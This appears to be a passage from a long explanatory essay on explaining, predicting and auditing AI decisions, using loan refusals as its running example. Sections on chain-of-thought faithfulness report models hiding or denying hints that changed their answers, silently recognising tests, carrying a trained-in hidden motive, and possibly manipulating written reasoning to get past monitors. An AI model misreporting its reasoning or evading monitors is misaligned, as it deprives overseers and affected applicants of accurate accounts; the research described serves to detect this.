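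The written account is itself an output, and it may not match the process that led to the answer. Barez and colleagues give the example of 36 + 59. Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, calculated this sum found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a memorised fact about the last digits. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The shoppers in the stocking experiment made a similar mistake about their own choices.

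Such accounts are difficult to check because nobody has a full list of the real causes to compare them with. Researchers therefore introduce a known cause themselves. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice questions. They reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct answer was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that the models often followed this pattern, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. Both models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the design.

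In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, disclose what influenced their answers. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer key in the question's metadata. When the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is accurate.

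*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Hints changed 10,276 answers. A language model acting as judge classified the reasoning as openly relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. The table shows eight of the models.

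| Model | Reasoning relies openly on the hint (strict judge) | Same, by a more lenient method | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
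| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The two scoring methods differ because the lenient one accepts any telltale phrase, whereas the judge checks whether the reasoning depends on the hint. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion. DeepSeek-R1's rate is also nearly twice the one Anthropic found, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, different criteria and possible updates to the model. None of these figures therefore measures a model's general rate of honesty, although comparisons within one study are still informative.

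The last column matters most to people who see only the final answer. Across all 12 models, words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. Part of the gap may instead come from the prompt, which told the models to select exactly one answer, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, the lender's letter would omit the factor that decided the applicant's case.

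### Incomplete accounts and false ones

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that testing whether a model's account mentions a hint that changed its answer confuses leaving something out with misreporting it. A language model's computation involves so many numbers that any readable account has to be selective. In the three small models they tested, at least 80% of the accounts failed to mention the hint. They then let the models try again many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 accounts would mention it came close to 90% for one model. Further attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or consisted of black squares next to the suggested answer. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through the reasoning without being named in it.

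Their distinction helps researchers see why an account is defective, and it shows that an omission does not make the rest of the account false. It is less useful to a refused applicant, who receives only one letter. If that letter omits the old address that led to her refusal, it does not give her the explanation she needs, even if every sentence in it is true.

Some explanations that models give are false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier tests in which reasoning models used a hint in their answers but denied seeing one. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even in response to ordinary questions without planted hints. For example, when researchers asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument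 each time.

### Explanations that help to predict the next decision

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because newer models follow them less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

Their alternative involves no tricks. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short profiles based mostly on real records and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether someone earns more than $50,000. Another model then predicted how the first would judge a similar person who differed in one or two details. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. An explanation that names what drove the first answer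 should improve the second prediction. Mayne and colleagues express the improvement as a share of what was possible:

Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the share of correct predictions rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations improved the predictions. No explanation can make predictions perfect when a model answers the same question differently from one run to the next, but in the two models checked for this, such inconsistency accounted for less than half of the shortfall.

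Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. In the income task, however, changes to education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to race or sex did not. This suggests that the explanations were misleading more because the models had trouble describing how they used relevant facts than because they tended to hide prejudice.

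When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gains fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from roughly 30–36% to 28–33%. A model's explanation of its own answer is therefore slightly more useful than another model's, but most of its value seems to come from reasoning that any competent model could have supplied.

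When a language model writes a counterfactual about its own decision, a tester can also check it by rerunning the model on the edited file. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) counts a counterfactual as faithful only if it reverses the model's own prediction.

### What tools for looking inside can verify

Other researchers compare written accounts with what happens inside the model. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses probes, which are small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal numbers whether it is using a particular strategy. One task was to multiply two-digit numbers by writing out two partial products and adding them. To test whether the answer depended on the written working, the researchers altered a partial product partway through and checked whether the final sum changed to match. If it did not,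 the model had recalled the answer from memory. They trained the probe on these examples and applied it to new ones. In 23.6% of its answers, Qwen3-8B wrote out consistent working that, by the probe's estimate, did not affect the result.

Across three small models and three tasks, agreement between the written account and the probe scored between 0.448 and 0.759, where 1 is perfect. Hong and colleagues then rewarded models for agreement as well as for correct answers, and the best training method for each case raised the score by about a quarter on average. On multiplication, the models' calculations changed to match their written accounts. On the other tasks, which involved planted hints and questions about people's relatives, the models kept their old strategy but their accounts of it became more accurate. Either change would be useful in a system that has to explain its decisions. But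 the probes were right only 83% to 91% of the time, so training a model to agree with them may also teach it their mistakes.

Probes can pick up information that a reader of the text would miss. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes applied before a model had written any reasoning predicted its use of a hint just as well as another language model did after reading the whole text. But someone has to decide in advance what a probe should look for, so an auditor who never suspects old addresses will not train a probe to detect them.

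Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns a set of internal numbers into a text description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic used the method on two of its 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions indicated 16% of the time that Claude recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this in its reasoning.

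In another experiment, automated auditors looked for a hidden motive that researchers had trained into an older model. They found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% without it. Producing the descriptions takes a lot of computation, and they sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements and tries to confirm its findings by other means. Such evidence can help investigators decide where to look, but it is too unreliable to serve as the stated reason for refusing a loan.

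Better checks may become more important as models become more capable. Hong and colleagues cite an Anthropic assessment that Claude Mythos Preview may surpass Opus 4.6 at manipulating its written reasoning to get past monitors. Results from tasks such as guessing incomes, where a model gains nothing from a false account, may not carry over to tasks where a false account would benefit it. A lender can take a simpler precaution by letting a formula make the decision and using a language model only to word the letter. A clerk can then check the letter against the formula.

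### Whether explanations help the people who read them

A faithful explanation can still fail to make a decision seem fair. Binns and colleagues showed people invented refusals of loans, promotions and cheap car insurance, explained in different styles. One style gave the weight of each factor, as attribution does; another gave the change in a factor that would have reversed the decision, as a counterfactual does; another described a similar past customer; and another gave statistics for people of the same age or sex. In an online study, 325 participants each saw a single style or no explanation. The style made little difference to how fair they found the process or how deserved they found the outcome.

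When 65 other participants saw all four styles applied to the same person, they judged the past-customer explanation less fair than the counterfactual one. In interviews with 19 people, some objected to judging one person by another's record, while one approved of a refusal that came with a way to succeed next time, saying "reject him, but give him alternatives". The decisions were fictional and affected none of the participants. Style mattered least when participants saw only one explanation, as most applicants do when they receive one letter from one lender.

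People who use a system's advice also need explanations to help them notice when the advice is wrong, but the results are often disappointing. In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model, and showed only some of them how it worked. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see how the model worked were worse at spotting and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.

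In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations lead people to over-rely on AI advice. The 1,626 participants judged the tone of reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People working with the AI were no more accurate when they saw explanations than when they saw only the system's confidence.

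Explanations can help if they make checking easy. In five experiments with 731 participants, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer took much less effort than solving the maze alone. By that standard, the loan formula is a good explanation for a loan officer because the officer can check the sum in seconds, while a page of fluent prose about the applicant's "overall financial profile" offers nothing to check.

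### The dispute over readable models

Rudin's opponents accept that readable models are easier to explain but deny that this justifies worse results. In 2020 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an opaque AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He then asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London similarly argued from medical history that careful testing justifies trust even without an explanation. Doctors have prescribed effective drugs for decades without knowing how they work, because trials showed that patients did better with them.

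Rudin argues that a carefully built readable model usually predicts about as well as an opaque one when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as income, age and earlier defaults. Many models tend to fit such data almost equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. The argument is weaker for images, sound and free text, where single pixels or letters mean little alone and opaque networks predict much better.

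Testing a model's accuracy can miss dangerous patterns it has learned. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how researchers had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The most accurate was a neural network. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it gave the one who died the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model. But a readable set of rules trained on the same data included a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real in the data because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that followed the rule and sent them home would have put them in danger. The researchers decided against using the network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that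 nobody could see.

Testing the model on further records from the same hospitals would have made the mistake look correct, because those records contained the same pattern. London's standard is stricter. A trial that followed patients after doctors used the model's advice could have revealed the harm, though some patients might have suffered it first. The case therefore counts much more against opaque models that have passed only the usual test on old data than against those that have passed a proper trial.

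Testing alone is a poor basis for trusting lending decisions, as it is for sentencing, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its accuracy figures therefore leave out the applicants with the most reason to complain, unless it approves some of them as an experiment. Readable models also do well on the kind of data lenders use. A lender that prefers an opaque model should at least have to show that the best readable one it could build predicts worse, and by how much. If the opaque model wrongly refused 8% of sound applicants and the readable one 10%, the opaque model would approve 200 more of every 10,000 sound applicants. The lender would have to weigh that real benefit against the greater difficulty that the 800 people still wrongly refused would have in finding out why.

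## How predictability is measured and where it fails

An applicant who knows a lender's formula can work out the decision before applying, but one facing an opaque model has to apply and wait. If the lender uses a language model, the same application may get a different decision on a second try. *Ethically Aligned Design* does not settle who should be able to predict what. People use "predictable" for at least four properties, and each needs its own test.

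| Property | What it means for a loan | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same file gets the same answer every time | Share of pairs of runs that agree |
| Like treatment | Files that differ only in irrelevant details get the same answer | Change in the approval rate when a tester alters one such detail |
| Foreseeability | The applicant can tell in advance what the answer will be, and plan | Error of applicants' own forecasts |
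| Known limits | The lender can tell in advance which decisions are likely to be wrong | Accuracy of forecasts of the system's mistakes |

A system can have some of these properties and lack others. A program that refused every application with an odd reference number would be repeatable, but it would treat like cases differently, and applicants who didn't know the rule couldn't foresee a refusal. A lender may know that its model is unreliable for self-employed people and send their files to a loan officer, while the applicants know nothing about it. Predictability is worth little on its own, since a program that refused everyone would be repeatable and even-handed, and its decisions would be easy to foresee.

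### A borderline application

Suppose a lender asks a language model to decide on a borderline application, and the model approves it in 70% of runs. Two runs agree if both approve or both refuse:

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

If a system independently approves the same file 70% of the time on each run, two runs will agree 58% of the time. This is only slightly better than two tosses of a fair coin, which agree half the time. Resubmitting also improves an applicant's odds, since three submissions of the same file give a 97% chance of at least one approval.

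The lender could run the file five times and take the majority answer. The chance of approval then rises to 84%, and two such votes agree 73% of the time, but this takes five times as much computing. The lender could also fix the random numbers that the software uses, so that an identical file always gets the same answer. The decision would then be repeatable but just as arbitrary, because it would depend on which numbers were fixed, and a stray space on the form may be enough to change it.

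Variation between runs also complicates tests of whether a system treats like cases alike. A tester might submit the borderline file twice, changing only the applicant's first name, and get two different answers. The answers would differ in 42% of such tests even if the name made no difference, so the tester has to run each version many times and compare approval rates. A rate of 70% under one name and 55% under another, over several hundred runs each, would be strong evidence that the name affects the decision.

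To measure foreseeability, a researcher can ask people for the probability of approval and compare their forecasts with what happens. The usual yardstick is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is a forecast between 0 and 1, and oᵢ is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it refuses. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the borderline file, a forecaster who always says 70% scores, on average,

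0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Claiming certainty of approval would give a worse score, 0.30. The best strategy under this rule is to state the probability one actually believes.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues that forecasting AI systems should be its own research field, does the same calculation for a biased coin to show that even the best possible forecaster cannot score zero when the outcome is partly chance. But a score of 0.21 can also come from ignorance. If a lender's model always gives the same answer for the same file and approves 70 of 100 applicants, someone who gives each a 70% chance of approval will also score 0.21, although someone with a copy of the model could score 0. Rerunning the files is an easy way to tell chance from ignorance.

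A separate question is whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that things he calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. He can achieve this by giving every applicant the lender's overall approval rate, but that tells them nothing about their own cases. A more useful forecaster might give 60 of the 100 applicants a 90% chance of approval, of whom 54 are approved, and the other 40 a 40% chance, of whom 16 are approved. He is just as well calibrated, but he also separates likely approvals from likely refusals, which researchers call discrimination, and his Brier score falls to 0.15.

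### Why a language model's answer changes

The software that runs a language model normally picks each piece of text at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the most likely piece. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most likely piece, so the output should not vary by chance.

A language model set to temperature zero should in principle give the same answer to the same request every time, but in practice its answers can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens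 (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines traced the variation to batching, the practice of handling several users' requests together, rather than to parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed. The size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the software divides up its sums, and so how it rounds. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes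 afterwards builds on that word, so in principle server load could change the decision on a borderline loan application.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the relevant operations to always add in the same order, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of this software, compared with 26 seconds normally. The slowdown matters for a chatbot with millions of users but is trivial for a lender with a few hundred files a day. The Feynman test used a single prompt and long answers. A model that replies only "approve" or "refuse" has far fewer chances to diverge than one that reasons at length before deciding.

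Repeatable software would not remove two other causes of variation. A model may respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts, and the model itself may be replaced. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a software vendor's guide, warns that companies offering models over the internet change the models or how they run them without notice, but it gives no figures for how often this happens. A lender can avoid unannounced changes by running a downloaded model on its own machines. Otherwise, it can keep 1,000 old application files and rerun them regularly. If 30 answers have changed since last week, it can investigate before using the new version to decide applications.

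### Inconsistent refunds

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one set of 26 tasks, the models worked as customer service agents (systems that take actions with software tools) for an airline, issuing refunds, changing bookings and processing cancellations. These tasks give some idea of how much predictability matters for decisions about people, because an official who applies benefit rules does similar work with higher stakes.

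Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. If p is the share of attempts that succeeded, the consistency of a task is

(2p − 1)²

which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five give only 0.36, and a success rate of 70% gives 0.16. Consistency was low in every model, and newer models did not reliably do better across the airline tasks and a second set of general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of tackling a task. The measure ignores whether the agent is right, so one that gets the same refund wrong every time scores 1.

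Rabanser and colleagues also had another model reword each task five times without changing its meaning, as a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". In another test, they simulated technical faults, such as tools that failed to respond. Most models handled the faults well, but many did noticeably worse after rewording, and the newest showed only modest improvement. Sensitivity to wording is the more worrying weakness for a benefits office, because claimants describe the same circumstances in very different words.

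The score for rewording probably understates how much rewording changes results. It is the accuracy after rewording divided by the accuracy before, with any improvement counted as no change. If a model solved 60 of 100 tasks in the original wording and a different 60 after rewording, it would get a perfect score even though as many as 80 results had changed. A claimant whose own result got worse is not helped by an improvement in someone else's.

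Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes or ambiguities in them. This made the models look much better calibrated, because a faulty answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. A lender that tests a model against the lender's past decisions risks the same distortion wherever those decisions were wrong. The remaining 26 tasks are a small sample, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The finding that repeated runs often disagree is better supported than any ranking of models by consistency.

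### Forecasting mistakes case by case

A lender may be able to use an unreliable model if it knows where the mistakes will occur. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which succeeds 62.5% of the time. One does worse on more winding roads and another in thicker fog, so an operator can keep the first on straight roads and avoid using the second in fog. Two others fail without any obvious pattern, so nobody can tell when to use them.

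The paper calls the conditions in which a system will predictably work its "validity envelope". For a lending model, this might cover salaried applicants with several years of credit history and exclude people who recently arrived in the country. The lender would let the model decide inside the envelope and have staff decide outside it. To draw the boundary, the lender needs a forecaster that estimates the probability of a mistake in each case. The forecaster may be a person, the system itself or a separate program.

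The paper also gives a formal definition. In simplified form, with a score S such as the Brier score, where lower is better, it is

Unpredictability = the lowest average of S(forecast, outcome) that any method in F achieves

where F is the set of forecasting methods that someone can afford. A system can therefore be predictable for a bank with computers and thousands of past cases but unpredictable for an applicant with a leaflet. The definition also gives a perfect score to a system that always fails, which is why the paper wants developers to balance predictability against performance.

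Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, built such forecasters for language models. They started from the premise that a model's average score does little to predict whether it will answer the next question correctly. One small DeepSeek model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly on one mathematics test and 13.3% on another, although both supposedly measure mathematical reasoning.

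The researchers, who include José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, wrote 18 scales to rate how much a question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, or of knowledge in areas such as natural science. Each scale starts at 0, and its top level covers everything from 5 up. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions on every scale, and its ratings largely agreed with those of five people. Fifteen models then answered the questions. For each model, the researchers trained a small program to estimate the probability of a correct answer from the question's ratings and how easy the answer was to guess.

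Discrimination is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. A forecaster that uses only the model's average accuracy scores 0.5. The table gives the results, including those for two individual models from the 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues. The average across models gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

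| Questions used for the test | Average of 15 models | GPT-4o | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Tasks the forecaster had never seen | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks it had never seen | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

These are good results for a method that needs only 19 numbers about each question and doesn't use the model's internals. The forecasts were also well calibrated, with an average error of 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on unfamiliar benchmarks. The drop in the last row is largest for models that reason at length before answering, like o1, and developers have since built many more of these. Zhou and colleagues suggest that better coverage and harder questions would help. None of the 15 models is recent, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

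Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports that the method predicts success or failure correctly about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and a large Llama model. By comparison, always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been right 71% of the time on the researchers' question set, because that is the share it answered correctly.

Exam questions also have answer keys, which loan applications lack. A lender sees repayments only from the people it approved, so it can train a forecaster to recognise bad approvals but hardly to recognise wrongful refusals, which are the mistakes that matter most to applicants.

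### Models that guess

The simplest way to predict a model's mistakes would be to use its own confidence ratings, if they were reliable. Rabanser and colleagues asked their agents to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration, which is how closely average confidence matches the actual success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, which is how well the ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones, had improved on the airline tasks but not on the general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent that reports 80% confidence in everything and is right 80% of the time is well calibrated, but staff can't use its ratings to find the 20% of decisions that are wrong.

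Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business, measures how often models guess. The firm defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

so it covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest rates, about 4%. Third is LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, with 8%, so a low rate does not require a large model.

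The most knowledgeable model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it does not answer correctly.

A model with a high hallucination rate can still give mostly correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 fully answers 91 of every 100 questions, and about 12 of those 91 answers are wrong, or 13%. A more cautious model that could correctly answer only 30 questions and guessed on a tenth of the other 70 would have a hallucination rate of 10%, but 7 of its 37 answers would be wrong, or 19%. The first model suits someone who wants the fewest false answers among those given, while the second suits someone who relies on "I don't know" to decide which files need a human, because it gives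 that response to nine out of ten questions it can't answer. Factual questions are also only part of a lending or benefit decision, and a model that responds "I don't know" to a question about a statute may still misjudge a claimant with confidence.

### What Deep Blue's makers could predict

Bostrom and Yudkowsky give a reason to think that some unpredictability comes with skill, whereas most of the failures described so far look like defects that better engineering might reduce. To build a machine that played better chess than they did, the programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had to give up predicting its moves. They could not have stored a move for every position, because there are far too many. Even if they could have, a machine that played only the moves they thought best would have played no better than they did, and none of them could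 have beaten Kasparov.

Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same of a future AI that works across many fields. Its makers might verify that it looks for solutions without harmful consequences, but they could not foresee which solution it would find. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an engineer who has no idea how her aeroplane will fly but assures everyone that the design is very safe. They concede that this sounds bad, and insist on distinguishing such an assurance from mere hope. That distinction was relatively easy to make for Deep Blue, since anyone could let it play and count the wins.

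The evidence on language models only partly supports the argument. Larger models were often less consistent in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. But Zhou and colleagues found that the weakest models were among the hardest to forecast, and that GPT-4o, one of the more capable, was the easiest to forecast on familiar tasks. These forecasts concern whether an answer will be right, not what the model will write, so they resemble predicting that Deep Blue will win rather than predicting its moves.

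The argument also applies less to lending than to chess. Deep Blue had to find moves that its makers would have missed. A lender could benefit from a model that detects risks its staff overlook, but a readable model often predicts about as well as an opaque one from tables of incomes and debts, so the lender may gain little by giving up predictability. The argument is stronger for medical scans or fraud detection, where much of the system's value comes from finding what people miss.

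### Whether predictable goals are enough for an applicant

A bank might answer a complaint that its model is unpredictable by saying that the model reliably keeps defaults below 3%. This prediction about the bank's goal is useful to shareholders and regulators, but it does not help an applicant decide whether to give notice on her flat. In chess, the person who relies on the prediction also wants the win, whereas the applicant has no particular interest in the bank's default rate, and a model can achieve that rate while refusing her for no good reason.

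Promises about limits are more useful to the applicant. A developer can build a model so that a higher income never lowers the score, other things being equal, and the bank can tell applicants so. The bank can also guarantee some results. Suppose the lender with the formula from the last section (twice the income minus three times the debt) switches to an opaque model, but promises to approve anyone who scores at least 80 on the old formula and to refuse anyone below 40. People in those two ranges can plan with confidence. The applicant with 45 points learns nothing from the promise, although borderline applicants have the most need to know. The bank must also lend to some people whom the new model rates as bad risks. Widening the guaranteed ranges would help more applicants but leave fewer decisions to the model.

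An applicant who can run the model does not need to work out its decision herself. A bank could let people enter their details and see the result before they formally apply, as many lenders already do with eligibility checks. Kasparov could not try out a line of play on Deep Blue before choosing his move because he was playing against it, but a mortgage applicant is not the bank's opponent. The check has to use the same model as the real decision, and the bank has to honour the result for long enough to be useful, say 90 days, even if it retrains the model in the meantime. A fraud office could not offer such a check without helping fraudsters practise avoiding detection.

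Even an honest check covers only the near future. Someone who plans to save for three years before buying a house will be assessed by a lending model that does not exist yet, so testing the current one cannot show how her application will be decided. She needs the bank to commit to a rule, such as a minimum deposit, and to announce any change well in advance. Courts provide similar predictability when they follow precedent.

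## How AI decisions are audited

An applicant can't tell whether a bank has kept its promise to approve everyone above a certain score, because she sees only her own result. Someone has to examine the bank's decisions as a whole. An audit begins with a criterion, the standard the system should meet. The auditor then settles the scope (which system, which decisions, which months), gathers evidence, runs tests and reports a finding. If the auditor finds that the system doesn't meet the criterion, the bank needs a remedy.

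*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that American and European rules both call for audits of AI, but that it is often unclear what "auditing" an AI means.

### Criterion and scope

An audit criterion is usable only if two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same answer, and "fair" is too vague to meet that standard. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, derives its criteria from the law that applies to the system. For hiring software in New York City, the criteria cover differences in outcome between groups, the employer's governance of the software and the employer's assessment of the risks.

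Reasonable criteria can conflict, as Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) show in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* with the dispute over Compas, the program that scored Eric Loomis. Its critics found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants medium or high risk over twice as often as white defendants. Its makers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both statements were true. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second high risk, and 60% of the labels are correct in each group. It then wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who won't reoffend (40%), but only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). It also catches 60% of future reoffenders in each group. If a program gets some high-risk labels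 right and others wrong, it can't equalise all three measures between groups that reoffend at different rates, so an auditor has to say which she used and why.

An audit's findings also depend on its scope. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules don't specify whether an audit should cover the software alone or the whole hiring process. A lending model might treat two groups alike while loan officers overrule it mostly in favour of one. An audit of the model alone would miss this. If staff instead correct a biased model's mistakes, an audit of final decisions could miss the model's bias.

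### The records an auditor needs

Much of the evidence for an audit has to exist before the audit begins. Cobbe and colleagues borrow an approach from English administrative law, the law on how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the process was proper rather than whether the answer was right. For example, it asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can ask the same about a bank's decision by checking what information went into its model, often without understanding how the model works.

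Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages and recommend keeping records at each. The last column of the table applies them to the mortgage case.

| Stage | Records to keep | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Purpose, impact assessment, contracts with suppliers | Whether anyone saw old addresses as a risk before the bank bought the model |
| Model building | Sources of data, choice of inputs, training settings, test results | Whether the model learned from loan officers' past discrimination |
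| Decision-making | Inputs, output, model version, time, what staff saw and did | Whether the model or a loan officer refused a particular applicant |
| Investigation | Earlier audits, findings and the changes that followed | Whether the bank fixed a fault it already knew about |

The third row is the log of individual decisions, which European law also requires for some systems. In the lender example, the score is twice income minus three times debt, in thousands of pounds, and the pass mark is 60. The log shows that an applicant with an income of 45 and debts of 15 scored 45 and was refused. If she can prove that she owed only 10, her score should have been 60 and the lender should have approved her. The error was in the data, not the formula, so studying the model would not have revealed it. The log also needs the model's version number, because once the model has been retrained, an auditor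 can't rerun an earlier decision without knowing which version made it.

Cobbe and colleagues insist that logs capture what staff actually do, since daily practice tends to depart from the manual. They also warn against recording everything, which endangers privacy and can leave the auditor with too much to review. Companies that buy software need a contract that lets them obtain records from the supplier. In an Australian case they cite, a man could not find out how a program had calculated his rental subsidy because the program belonged to another company, which treated it as protected intellectual property.

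### Proving that a rule was followed

A bank may refuse to reveal its rule for deciding applications, and an applicant may suspect that the bank changed the rule for her. In the 2017 law review article "Accountable Algorithms", Joshua Kroll and colleagues showed how cryptography could be used to check whether the bank had done so without making the rule public.

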